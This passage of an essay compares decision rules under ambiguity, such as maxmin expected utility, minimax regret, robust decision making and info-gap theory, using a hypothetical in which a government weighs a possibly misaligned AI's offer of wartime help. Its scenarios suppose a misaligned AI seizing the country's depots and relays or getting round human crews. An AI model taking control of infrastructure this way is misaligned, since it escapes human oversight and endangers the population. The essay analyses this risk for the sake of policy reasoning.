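Climate negotiators deal with unknown probabilities at work, so they are a better comparison for the cabinet than the usual student volunteers. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) ran an experiment at the 2015 Paris climate conference. They presented participants with urns of red and black balls, each urn involving a different kind of uncertainty. The participants came from 52 countries and included negotiators, researchers, journalists and people from business, according to Todesco's *Policy Makers React to Ambiguity Like Other Humans Do*, a news article from Bosetti's university. The sample was only 80 policymakers, with another 189 students in a laboratory version, according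 to *Berger and Bosetti (2020) on Ambiguity Attitudes of Policymakers* (2022), a summary of the paper.

The policymakers were generally ambiguity averse. Todesco's article took this to mean that they "do not act rationally", but the paper itself concludes that their aversion isn't necessarily irrational. Which reading is right depends on whether such people are simply bad at combining probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an urn is all red or all black. The chance of drawing red is one half, but working that out takes a calculation, and someone who avoids both this urn and one with unknown contents may just be avoiding calculations. Berger and Bosetti found that participants' country and quantitative skill affected their attitude to compound risks like the coin and the urn, but not to ambiguity. In an earlier paper, *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (Berger and Bosetti, 2016), they found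 that most students and policymakers combined known probabilities correctly when the problem was simple enough, but were still not neutral about ambiguity.

That earlier paper also found evidence of constant relative ambiguity aversion, a pattern that log x, −1/x and −1/x³ all follow. This gives some support to using transforms from this family, but the decision in the war example depends on which one the government uses.

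Actuaries offer another test of whether ambiguity aversion is really a dislike of complexity. They price complex risks for a living, so if it is, they should show almost none. Bosetti, Berger and Ilke Aydogan ran an experiment at an international actuarial conference in Berlin. According to the headline of Bocconi University's account of the work, risk experts fear the unknown just as much as everyone else.

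Some experiments may understate how common ambiguity aversion is. Researchers often ask participants to make several choices, then pay them for one picked at random. Suppose a participant bets on red in one question and on black in another, both from the same unknown urn. If r is the share of red balls and each question is equally likely to count, her chance of winning is ½r + ½(1 − r), which is one half whatever r is. The payment method has removed the ambiguity, so she can appear neutral to ambiguity even if she is averse to it. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) estimate in *Randomize at your own Risk* that about half of their ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices in this way.

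A common preference can still be a mistake. The experiments make a mistake in calculation less likely, because people who can do the calculation still avoid the unknown urn. The leading theorists who stood by their answers to Ellsberg are better evidence on whether the attitude survives reflection, though there were only a handful of them. The results matter more directly to the government if officials should follow citizens' attitudes, since ministers then need to know what those attitudes are. But the participants were betting on coloured balls, not deciding whether to take advice from an AI, and someone who avoids an unknown urn for a prize might feel differently when the option with known odds is to lose a war.

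### Unanimity and the choice to pause AI

Without a default to fall back on, a chooser who demands agreement across the whole range may get no verdict at all. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that everyone is in this position who tries to do what is best for all beings, however distant in space and time. His argument has three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on these grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
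- If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no reason to expect that either action would come out ahead, or that the two would tie.
- We do understand them that coarsely, partly because many possible consequences have never occurred to anyone.

He concludes that impartial concern for everyone's good never justifies preferring one action to another. He applies this to work on AI safety, which looks beneficial under some reasonable estimates and harmful under others, with only arbitrary ways of weighing those estimates.

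*From Cluelessness to Clarity* (2026), a reply to DiGiovanni, applies his rule to pausing AI development. A pause would give safety research, law and the public time to prepare. But reckless developers might ignore it, and the others might keep building systems and release them all at once when it ended. Pausing does better in some scenarios and continuing in others, so unanimity favours neither. Making one option somewhat better would not settle the choice either. In the war example, if the value of victory rose from 100 to 120, accepting would still be worth only 36 at the highest probability of misalignment in the range, less than the 40 from refusing.

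One objection is that unforeseeable effects should cancel out, so we can decide based on the foreseeable ones. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unforeseeable effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. Another objection is that we have to do something. He agrees, but says that having to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for either option. He thinks honesty, compassion and other values can still guide us.

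His conclusion therefore doesn't directly apply to a government that mainly wants to protect its own people over the next few years. DiGiovanni allows that we can trust our comparisons when we understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. The generals may meet both conditions for ordinary campaigns, but they meet neither for predicting what this AI would do with the country's depots.

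The verdict then depends on which probabilities belong in the range. In *AMA* (2026), an online question session, DiGiovanni says that nobody has a complete standard for this, and that he would include all the candidates when choosing one seems arbitrary. Because the rule requires unanimity, a small change in one probability can change the verdict. If the chief scientist's figure were 0.59 instead of 0.7, every probability in the range would favour accepting, but at 0.61 the government would again have no verdict.

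*From Cluelessness to Clarity* proposes asking which option has the less terrible worst case, but acknowledges that this gives a tie when applied to AI development. If development continues, someone may deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. If responsible developers pause, reckless ones may make the same mistake. The essay then suggests comparing how far measures such as testing, monitoring and staged release could improve each worst case, but leaves that comparison to people in the industry. Its rule is close to maximin, so it also depends on which disasters people imagine. The rule often gives an answer where unanimity doesn't, but that is little reason to adopt it, since a coin toss would also give one. It needs an argument for putting the worst case first, and the essay mostly asserts that bad outcomes matter more under uncertainty.

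Vinding makes a more serious criticism of unanimity, which is that one outlying probability can eliminate an otherwise clear preference, even though the edge of the range is itself vague. He proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. One measure he explores takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value and divides it by half the combined width of those ranges. In the war example, this gives (60 − 40) / 30, or about 0.67 in favour of accepting. A judge of the essay competition Vinding entered objects that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the sign of such a measure.

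Comparing midpoints makes the decision less sensitive to the chief scientist's estimate. Even if she became certain that the AI was misaligned, accepting would be worth between 0 and 90, with a midpoint of 45, and the government would accept. It would refuse only if the head of intelligence also raised his estimate, for example from 0.1 to 0.3, which would lower the midpoint to 35.

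## Robust decision making: look for an option that is good enough in most futures

The rules described so far are for choosing from a finished list of options. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND developed around 2000, is also a way to improve the list. Analysts who use it look for a strategy that does reasonably well in a wide range of plausible futures, even if another strategy would do better in the future they think most likely.

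Mogensen and Thorstad trace robust decision making to the worry that a policy that looks best under one guess at the probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that the evidence leaves open. They think rules that use a range of probabilities can also go wrong. Maxmin expected utility and Hurwicz's weighted version depend only on the ends of the range, so doing well under moderate assumptions does not count in a policy's favor.

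### How the RAND method works

Scenario planners traditionally wrote two or three stories about the future and prepared for each. Computers allowed RAND's analysts to try a strategy in thousands of futures, or as RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* puts it, to "stress test strategies over myriad plausible paths into the future". They work in five steps:

1. They build a model that calculates how a strategy turns out under a given set of assumptions about the world.
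2. They list some candidate strategies with the people who have to decide.
3. They give each uncertain quantity a plausible range and generate many combinations of values. Each combination is one possible future, and they run every strategy in each of them.
4. They search the results for the conditions under which a strategy fails. An algorithm might find, for example, that most of a strategy's failures occur when energy is cheap and growth is slow.
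5. They redesign the strategy to cope with those conditions, or add a new one, and run the simulations again.

### Taxes, subsidies and 1,611 futures

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise low-emission energy. In standard economic theory, a tax is the most efficient policy unless markets fail in some way. Markets might fail here because early buyers of a new technology help everyone else by showing how well it works and bringing its price down.

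In their model, simulated producers choose between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The producers differ in what they want from a technology and learn about its performance by asking others who have used it. The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them very uncertain. Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations of parameter values that reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995, and in which no technology took less than 20 years to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market. They found 1,611 plausible combinations, with projected emissions during the twenty-first century ranging from 1 billion tonnes a year to over 30 billion.

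They compared three strategies:

- The carbon tax started at $100 a ton and rose by 5 per cent a year, but went back to $100 if the world economy began to shrink.
- The subsidy covered 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended once the technology had half the market, or if it had less than a fifth after 15 years.
- The combined strategy used both.

Robalino and Lempert varied only the five parameters that mattered most and held the others at their averages, because running every strategy in every future would have taken too long and produced results too complicated to interpret. They scored each strategy by its regret, which here means how far the world's economic output from 1995 to 2045 fell short of what the best of the three strategies would have achieved.

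The tax alone did best when producers differed little, learned little from one another and gained little from falling prices. When these effects were larger, the combined strategy did best. The subsidy alone was never a viable response to climate change.

Robalino and Lempert worked out how likely a policymaker would have to think these effects were before preferring the combined strategy, rather than estimating the likelihood themselves. The threshold was about one chance in three. They then searched roughly 5,000 more points for exceptions and found that the tax alone was also better in a few other cases, such as when producers learned nothing from each other.

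The study identifies what the choice depends on, but only within a simplified model. Robalino and Lempert say that their account of how producers learn almost certainly represents real networks poorly, and that this makes it hard to give definitive policy advice.

### What is good enough in a war?

Advocates of the method often pair it with a decision rule called robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough in as many plausible futures as possible. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough instead of searching for the best.

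In the war example, we can treat each probability of misalignment p between 0.1 and 0.7 as one future. Accepting is worth 100(1 − p) and refusing is worth 40. The ministers' threshold for "good enough" determines which option meets it in more futures.

| Value that counts as good enough | Accepting qualifies | Share of the range in which accepting qualifies | Refusing qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
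| 35 | up to a probability of 0.65 | 92% | always |
| 50 | up to a probability of 0.5 | 67% | never |

If 35 is good enough, the government should refuse, and if it needs at least 50, it should accept. A higher standard favours the gamble because refusing can never yield more than 40. The choice changes at exactly 40, so the ministers are deciding whether they could tolerate defeat, which they may find easier than estimating the probability of misalignment. But a cabinet that needs 39 would refuse and one that needs 41 would accept, and it is hard to believe that anyone could measure their needs so finely. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in RAND's work on where to set the standard, and presume that decision-makers set their own.

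### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a related approach, info-gap theory, which starts from a best guess and measures how wrong the guess could be before an option stops being good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011), by Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, defends this kind of choice as a general standard of rationality when probabilities are unclear. They argue that people who try to maximise utility in such cases may be deceiving themselves.

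Let r be the value the government requires and h the error in its best guess of 0.3. At worst, the true probability is 0.3 + h, so accepting is good enough as long as

100 × (1 − 0.3 − h) ≥ r, which gives h ≤ 0.7 − r/100

An option's robustness is the largest error it can tolerate. If the government requires 35, accepting tolerates an error of 0.35, while refusing tolerates any error, so refusing is more robust. If the government requires 50, accepting tolerates an error of 0.2, while refusing is not good enough however accurate the guess is. As before, the preference reverses at a requirement of 40.

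If a government's best guess at the probability of misalignment is 0.3, accepting is worth 70 under the formula. But a government that needs the full 70 will fall short if the true probability is even slightly higher.

This reverses maxmin expected utility. The government fixes the lowest expected value it will tolerate and calculates how wide the range of probabilities can be without the expected value falling below it. It therefore doesn't have to defend 0.1 and 0.7 as the ends of the range, but it does rely on its best guess. If that guess were 0.5 rather than 0.3, accepting would have no robustness when the government requires a value of at least 50.

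### Does counting futures assume probabilities?

The ministers may also be unsure how bad defeat would be. Suppose its value could be anything from 0 to 80. We can build a grid of futures, evenly spaced over the possible values of defeat and the possible probabilities of misalignment. The table gives the share of these futures in which accepting is worth more than refusing, for three ranges of the probability of misalignment.

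| Value of defeat | Probability from 0 to 1 | Probability from 0 to 0.5 | Probability from 0.1 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 60% | 100% | 83% |
| 60 | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| 80 | 20% | 40% | 17% |
| Every value from 0 to 80 | 60% | 89% | 74% |

Accepting is better in 60 per cent of futures on the full grid, and in 89 per cent if the ministers leave out probabilities of misalignment above 0.5. The share rises only because they have changed which futures they count, without learning anything about the AI.

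Mogensen and Thorstad first object that such a count brings in the probabilities that the method was supposed to do without. The 60 per cent is the probability that accepting is better if every point on the grid is equally likely. They point out that this assumption has a long history in the field. Martin Starr's 1966 criterion, which RAND's researchers cite as an inspiration, explicitly gives every possible set of probabilities equal weight and picks the option that is best under most of them. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed measuring an option's robustness by the share of acceptable outcomes it keeps open. They noted that this is equivalent to maximising expected utility with equal probabilities, if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome 0.

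The result of spacing the futures evenly depends on the units, so even spacing isn't a neutral choice. With defeat again at 40 and the probability of misalignment ranging from 0.1 to 0.7, accepting is better below 0.6, which is 83 per cent of the range. In odds, the same range runs from 1:9 to 7:3, and the break-even point is 3:2. If an analyst spaces the futures evenly in odds, accepting is better in only 62.5 per cent of them.

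A further difficulty goes back to Savage. If one probability in the range is correct and the ministers give each an equal chance of being correct, they should put the probability of misalignment at the average, 0.4. They would then have the single probability they said they could not supply, and could maximise expected value.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that a measure is a probability only if it covers a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Philosophers such as James Joyce hold that vague evidence calls for an equally vague opinion, and that no single number within that opinion's range is correct. On this view, measuring part of the range is more like measuring the area of part of a field than stating how likely something is.

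Mogensen and Thorstad are not wholly persuaded by their own reply, and it seems weak in this case. Researchers often say that the probabilities are unknown, which implies that correct probabilities exist. The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. On the grid, defeat would have some particular value, even if nobody knows it yet, so weighting all its values equally amounts to assigning them probabilities.

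A better defence is to stop counting futures and ask Robalino and Lempert's backwards question. They report which beliefs would favour each policy and leave the reader to judge those beliefs, so they don't need to weight futures equally. For the war, this would mean reporting the break-even probability for each value of defeat. That assumes nothing about which futures are likely, but the government still has to choose. Lempert and colleagues have at times accepted this limit, writing in 2006 that their method "does not determine the best strategy".

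### When good enough is worse than available

Mogensen and Thorstad's other objection is that satisficing lets a chooser pick an option even when another is better in every future, because any option that meets the standard will do. If the government would settle for 25, for example, refusing late would be good enough in every future, even though refusing at once dominates it.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that being good enough in most futures can be necessary without being sufficient. The government can first find the options that meet its standard most often and then rule out any that are dominated. This handles the case of refusing late, but a related problem remains. Suppose one plan yields 36 whatever the AI's aims are, while another yields 100 if the AI is aligned and 34 if it is misaligned. Neither dominates. If the standard is 35 and the two states are the futures, the first plan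 meets the standard in both and the second in only one. The government would therefore choose the first plan, giving up 64 points if the AI is aligned to gain 2 if it is misaligned, because the rule gives no credit for anything above the standard. Maximin leads to the same kind of choice for a similar reason.

One reason to use a standard is that Starr's criterion, which counts how often each option is best, can give a different answer when an option is split into similar versions. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the probabilities in the range to voters. Under Starr's criterion, each voter chooses one favourite option, as in most elections. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option that is good enough. If 60 per cent of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone, the combination wins under Starr's criterion. If someone splits the combination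 into two versions with slightly different subsidies, its supporters may divide 30 to 30, and the tax alone wins. Voters who can approve both versions avoid this result. This matters for policy because anyone can divide a plan into as many variants as they like.

This argument needs a fixed standard, but RAND's researchers usually define good enough as having small regret, which depends on what other options are available. Suppose the government counts a regret of up to 50 as small. Accepting is then good enough in both states, until adding the diplomat's truce as an option raises the regret of accepting in the misaligned state from 40 to 70. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is better, especially for catastrophes. If global warming made the planet uninhabitable and nothing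 could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but we would still call the result a catastrophe. They also admit that some voting methods that need no standard may be better than approval voting. They consider this the biggest obstacle to defending robust satisficing for long-term policy.

### Improving the options

These objections don't refute the practitioners' strongest claim, because it is about how people come up with options. When an analysis shows where a strategy fails, the participants can propose a new one and test it in the same futures.

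Suppose the search shows that accepting fails mainly when the AI keeps control of the depots and relays after the war. The generals then propose a limited offer, in which army crews run the depots and can disconnect the relays by hand. Victory would be slower and costlier, so it is worth 80. If the AI is misaligned, it would do serious damage but could not take over, an outcome worth 30. These numbers are also invented.

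| Option | Value at 0.1 | Value at 0.7 | Reaches 35 | Reaches 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the full offer | 90 | 30 | up to 0.65 | up to 0.5 |
| Refuse | 40 | 40 | always | never |
| Accept the limited offer | 75 | 45 | up to 0.9 | up to 0.6 |

The limited offer beats refusing at every probability in the government's range. It reaches 50 more often than the full offer does, and reaches 35 throughout the range. A cabinet that needs 35 and a cabinet that needs 50 could therefore both choose it, although they disagreed about the original offer. The head of intelligence and the chief scientist could both prefer it to refusing without settling their argument about the AI. Robalino and Lempert sought robust strategies partly because a climate policy has to win over people with very different expectations. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025)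 argues that the field's methods can also repair "fractured conversations among policy experts, decisionmakers, and the public".

However, a government that follows expected value could also think of the limited offer. With a best guess of 0.3, it would value the limited offer at 65 and the full offer at 70, so it would still take the full one. The benefit comes from looking for better options, which people can do under any decision rule. This is a good reason to use RAND's method, but a much weaker reason to adopt robust satisficing.

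The improvement also depends on the model being accurate. If a misaligned AI could get round the army crews, the limited offer would yield 0 under misalignment and would be worse than the full offer at every probability of misalignment below 1. A simulation will include that possibility only if someone has thought of it. RAND's researchers accept that nobody can list every relevant factor in advance, so they encourage users to keep adding futures as well as strategies.

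There is little evidence that robust decision making leads to better results. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the claim that it does must be tested empirically. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the long-term effects of the policies have yet to appear, and that existing evaluations cover how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them.

### Has anyone used it for AI policy?

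Robust decision making has apparently not yet been applied to AI governance. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends the method to AI governance think tanks, and its author is "not aware of anyone doing this" in the field. This is one person's impression, not a systematic survey. The proposal distinguishes the method from forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and from existing work on AI scenarios, which it describes as more illustrative than comprehensive.

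The proposed model would generate tens of thousands of futures. One set might start with a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and vary whether the island's chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and how the Dutch government handles exports of chip-making machines. A think tank could then find out which of its policies fail and prepare alternatives. The proposal also warns that if several think tanks adapted the same model, they might all make the same mistakes.

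These decisions are about how to govern AI, and it would be harder to model whether to accept an AI's help. Robalino and Lempert could discard any assumptions that failed to reproduce the energy market of 1995, but the government can't check its assumptions about what a misaligned AI would do after winning a war, because no AI has won one before.

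## When the rules accept, when they refuse and what separates them

When refusing has a fixed payoff, most of the rules compare a number between 0 and 1 with the break-even probability, and the government should accept the AI's help if the number is lower. The rules give different verdicts because they use different numbers.

### One inequality for six rules

Write p for the probability of misalignment and p* for the break-even probability, (V − D) / (V − C). The advantage of accepting over refusing is then

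(V − C)(p* − p)

In the running example this is 100(0.6 − p).

A government that follows expected value accepts if its best guess for p is below p*. Under maxmin expected utility, it accepts if the top of its probability range is below p*. The same test applies under the status-quo rule when refusing is the default, because accepting must then be better than refusing throughout the range, which is true if it is better at the top.

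Minimax regret can also use the range. Call its ends L and H. Accepting falls furthest short at the top, by (V − C)(H − p*), and refusing falls furthest short at the bottom, by (V − C)(p* − L). The first shortfall is smaller when

(L + H) / 2 < p*

so this rule uses the midpoint of the range. The two rules that ignore probabilities do the same calculations with a range from 0 to 1. Minimax regret without probabilities uses the midpoint, one half, and maximin uses the top, 1.

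The last two columns of the table show how much one payoff in the running example can vary, with the others fixed, before each rule's verdict changes.

| Rule | Number compared with p* | In the running example | Accept if defeat is worth less than | Accept if the catastrophe is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Best guess | 0.3 | 70 | −100 |
| Minimax regret over the range | Midpoint of the range | 0.4 | 60 | −50 |
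| Minimax regret without probabilities | One half | 0.5 | 50 | −20 |
| Maxmin expected utility | Top of the range | 0.7 | 30 | 14 |
| Status-quo rule, refusing as default | Top of the range | 0.7 | 30 | 14 |
| Maximin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 |

Two rules disagree whenever the break-even probability lies between their numbers. If the ministers rate defeat at 55, for example, the break-even probability is 0.45. The government should then accept under expected value and minimax regret over the range, and refuse under the other four rules.

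Doctors have long used a comparison of this kind. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* credits Pauker and Kassirer with the "treatment threshold", the probability of sickness at which treating a patient is as good as not treating them. In practice, doctors seem to act on different thresholds from those expected utility implies. *The threshold model revisited* gives this as a reason few clinicians use the model, and says later researchers rebuilt it on regret and other theories.

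### Rules with other numbers

Hurwicz's weighted rule uses the number αH + (1 − α)L, where α is the weight on the worst case. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility* derives this formula for a treatment that may fail, when the result of not treating is known. For the war, a weight of 0.6 gives 0.46, which is below the cutoff of 0.6, so the government accepts.

The same note describes a model by Gajdos and colleagues that mixes the top of the range with the average probability rather than with the bottom. If the average is the government's best guess of 0.3, the mixed probability is 0.3 + 0.4α, and the government refuses once α is above 0.75. This version has the advantage that a chooser with no ambiguity aversion (α = 0) follows expected value.

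A second way to combine regret with a range is minimax expected regret, which *Maximin Safety* mentions as an extension of minimax regret to sets of probabilities. If the government works out its regret in each state and then averages it, the number is H / (1 + H − L) instead of the midpoint. In the running example this is 0.44 instead of 0.4. The two versions give the same result in all four cases below, but could differ if the break-even probability fell between their numbers.

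Robust satisficing doesn't fit the pattern because its verdict also depends on the value the ministers set as good enough. If that threshold is r, accepting is good enough at any probability of misalignment up to (V − r) / (V − C). This limit equals the break-even probability only when r equals D, the value of defeat.

### Four cases

Case A is the running example. The other three cases change it, again with made-up numbers:

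- **Case B** has a much worse catastrophe and a lower probability of misalignment. The catastrophe is worth −1000, the probability range is 0.001 to 0.2 and the best guess is 0.02.
- **Case C** has a much worse defeat, worth 5. Everything else is as in Case A.
- **Case D** makes the human threat ambiguous. Refusing leads to a tolerable peace worth 70 or a brutal occupation worth 10, and the chance of occupation is between 0.2 and 0.8. Accepting is as in Case A.

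The status-quo column assumes that refusing is the default.

| Case | Break-even probability | Expected value | Minimax regret over the range | Minimax regret without probabilities | Maxmin expected utility | Status-quo rule | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | 0.055 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
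| C | 0.95 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| D | No single value | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

The minimax regret verdicts assume that the government must accept all of the help or none. If it could take a share, with payoffs in proportion, minimax regret over the range would recommend taking 83 per cent in Case A, 27 per cent in Case B and 71 per cent in Case D. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* gives the largest regret of the best mixture as ab / (a + b), where a and b are the largest regrets of accepting all of the help and refusing it. In Case B that is 43, compared with 59 for refusing outright. These figures assume, as before, that an AI with part of the network could not seize the rest.

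### A terrible catastrophe with a small probability

In Case B, accepting is worth 100 − 1,100 × 0.02 = 78 at the best guess and −120 at the top of the range. The government accepts under expected value and refuses under the other five rules.

Neither change alone would produce this pattern. If the catastrophe were worth −1000 but the probabilities were those of Case A, every number in the first table would be far above the break-even probability of 0.055, and all six rules would recommend refusing. With Case B's probabilities and Case A's payoffs, every rule except maximin would recommend that the government accept.

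Whether the rules disagree depends on whether the break-even probability falls inside the range. The width of the range alone doesn't explain disagreement, since Case B's range is only a third as wide as Case A's. The worse the catastrophe is compared with defeat, the lower the break-even probability, and the more precisely the government has to know a small probability. An uncertainty of a few percentage points can change the verdict in Case B, though it made no difference in Case A.

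The midpoint is also a questionable summary of this range. The best guess of 0.02 is 20 times the bottom and a tenth of the top, so it is near the middle on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic midpoint is 0.1005, about five times the best guess. It depends almost entirely on the top of the range, since lowering the bottom from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce it by only 0.0005.

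Better evidence about the top of the range could resolve part of the disagreement between the rules. If the evidence lowered the top from 0.2 to 0.1, the midpoint would fall to about 0.05, and minimax regret over the range would recommend accepting. If it lowered the top to 0.05, maxmin expected utility and the status-quo rule would also recommend accepting. Minimax regret without probabilities and maximin would recommend refusing whatever the evidence was.

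Case B also shows that the rules have no fixed order of caution. In Case A, minimax regret without probabilities is less cautious than maxmin expected utility because it uses a lower number (0.5 against 0.7). In Case B it is more cautious, because the top of the range is only 0.2.

Mild ambiguity aversion is enough to reverse the expected-value verdict in Case B. In the model that mixes the top of the range with the best guess, the government refuses in Case B once it gives the top a weight of about one fifth. In Case A it would need a weight of three quarters. A cabinet could therefore ignore the choice between expected value and mild ambiguity aversion in Case A, but not in Case B.

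In Case B, robust satisficing can accept a gamble that five of the six rules in the table reject. If the ministers need at least 50, refusing never meets that requirement, while accepting meets it in the lowest 22 per cent of the range, so the government would accept.

### When defeat is nearly as bad as the catastrophe

The break-even probability is the possible gain (V − D) divided by the sum of that gain and the possible loss (D − C). In Case A this is 60 / (60 + 40), or 0.6. In Case B the loss rises to 1,040, so the break-even probability falls to about 0.055. In Case C the loss is only 5 and the gain is 95, so the break-even probability is 0.95.

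Accepting in Case C is worth 30 even at the top of the range, six times the value of defeat. Everyone who uses the range therefore accepts, as does a government that minimises regret without probabilities. A government that follows maximin refuses in order to avoid losing 5 points, and gives up between 25 and 85 points of expected value.

Cases B and C could describe two members of the same cabinet. The first thinks a misaligned AI would exterminate humanity but that the country would survive a defeat. The second thinks the enemy would destroy the country and that an AI takeover would be hardly worse. If both follow maxmin expected utility, the first refuses and the second accepts, and the first would still refuse with Case A's higher probabilities. Better evidence about the AI's aims would not necessarily lead them to agree, since they disagree mainly about what defeat and catastrophe would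 be like.

### Which option is the default

The status-quo rule uses the top of the probability range only when refusing is the default. When the default is an AI that already runs the depots, the rule uses the bottom of the range, and the government keeps the AI as long as that value is below the break-even probability.

In Case B the bottom of the range is 0.001 and the break-even probability is 0.055. A government that has not yet accepted the help refuses it, while one that already relies on the AI keeps it, even though there may be a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe worth −1000. The default affects the verdict exactly when the break-even probability lies inside the range. It has no effect under the other five rules.

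*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) helps explain why maxmin expected utility and the status-quo rule agree in Cases A, B and C. Unanimity leaves some options unranked, so the paper completes the ranking with a condition called "Caution", which favors a certain option over an uncertain one unless there is a compelling case for the uncertain one. Together with some standard axioms, this condition leads to maxmin expected utility.

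When refusing yields a certain 40, Caution favours it much as the status-quo rule favours a default, so the government accepts only if it can justify accepting at every probability. The two rules can lead to different choices if refusing is the default but its payoff is ambiguous, because Caution favours certain payoffs while the status-quo rule favours whatever is already in place. Gilboa and colleagues themselves call Caution a demanding assumption, and a chooser who drops it may complete the ranking in other ways.

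### When the human threat is ambiguous too

Case D differs from Case A only in that the government no longer knows what refusing is worth. Refusing is worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 22 if the chance of occupation is 0.8, and 58 if it is 0.2. The midpoint of this range is 40, chosen to match the value of refusing in Case A.

Maxmin expected utility compares the options' lowest expected values, which in Case D are 30 for accepting and 22 for refusing, so it now recommends accepting. An option's lowest expected value is the midpoint of its range minus half the range's width. The midpoint is 60 for accepting and 40 for refusing, a difference of 20. In Case A, subtracting half the width lowered accepting's value by 30 and refusing's by nothing, so accepting ended up below refusing. In Case D, refusing's value also falls, by 18, so accepting stays higher.

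Hurwicz's rule recommends accepting in Case D at every weight α from 0 to 1, because accepting is worth 90 − 60α and refusing is worth less, 58 − 36α. In Case A, the rule recommends refusing when α is above five sixths.

Medical researchers have found a similar effect. *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* (Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2013) shows that ambiguity aversion makes doctors more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous and less inclined when the treatment's effects are ambiguous. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) explains that ambiguity aversion favors the option with the narrower spread of expected utilities. Leaving the patient untreated has the wider spread if nobody knows how likely they are to be ill, while treatment has the wider spread if they are certainly ill and the treatment may fail.

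Case A resembles the unreliable treatment, because all the ambiguity comes from accepting. In Case D both options are ambiguous, but accepting is more so, because its values span 60 points while those for refusing span 36. A cautious government would therefore still prefer refusing if the two options had equal middle values. Caution would make it lean towards accepting only if it were more uncertain about the enemy than about the AI.

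The status-quo rule responds in the opposite way. Accepting is worth 30 at the top of its range and refusing is worth 58 at the bottom of the range for occupation, so accepting is not better in every combination. The government stays with its default, refusing. The effect is clearest in how far investigators would have to lower the top of the range for misalignment before the government accepted:

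| Rule | Refusing yields a certain 40 | Refusing is worth between 22 and 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | below 0.6 | below 0.78 |
| Status-quo rule | below 0.6 | below 0.42 |

Ambiguity about the enemy makes accepting easier to justify under the first rule and harder under the second.

Minimax regret over the range also recommends accepting. Manski's test for two options whose values each lie in a known interval compares how far each could fall short of the other. Accepting could fall at most 58 − 30 = 28 short of refusing, and refusing could fall at most 90 − 22 = 68 short of accepting. This is equivalent to comparing the midpoints of the two intervals, 60 for accepting and 40 for refusing. Minimax regret without probabilities gives the same recommendation, since the largest regret is 70 for accepting and 90 for refusing. So does expected value, since accepting is worth 70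 at the best guess and refusing is worth at most 58. Maximin recommends refusing, because the worst outcome of accepting is catastrophe, at 0, and the worst outcome of refusing is occupation, at 10.

### Whether the two unknowns are linked

These results assume that the probability of misalignment and the chance of occupation are unrelated. They might be linked, for example, if the AI will offer its help to the enemy when the government refuses. An aligned AI would then restrain the enemy, leaving the government with 70, while a misaligned one would do enough damage to leave it with 10.

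Refusing is now worth 70 − 60p, where p is the probability of misalignment, and accepting is worth 100 − 100p. Accepting is better at any p below 0.75, so it is better across the whole range from 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.7, accepting is worth 30 and refusing 28. A government that follows the status-quo rule therefore accepts, although the possible payoffs of refusing are the same as in Case D.

A stricter version of the status-quo rule misses this link. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study choosers who leave the default only if

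lowest expected value of the new option > highest expected value of the default

When the default outcome is certain, this rule agrees with the ordinary status-quo rule. With the linked threat, it compares 30 for accepting with 64 for refusing, and recommends refusing. But accepting is worth 30 only if the probability of misalignment is 0.7, and refusing is worth 64 only if it is 0.1, so the two figures can't both be right.

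Echenique and colleagues offer the rule mainly as a model of people who know roughly what each option could lead to but cannot compare options state by state. Such people can turn down an option that is better in every state, and the paper cites experiments on auctions and voting in which people fail to choose dominant options. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed a similar rule in 1983 as a robust alternative to expected utility. The rule is hard for the ministers to defend when they can work out how the two threats are connected, but a cabinet briefed separately on the AI and the enemy might follow it without noticing.

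### When all the rules agree

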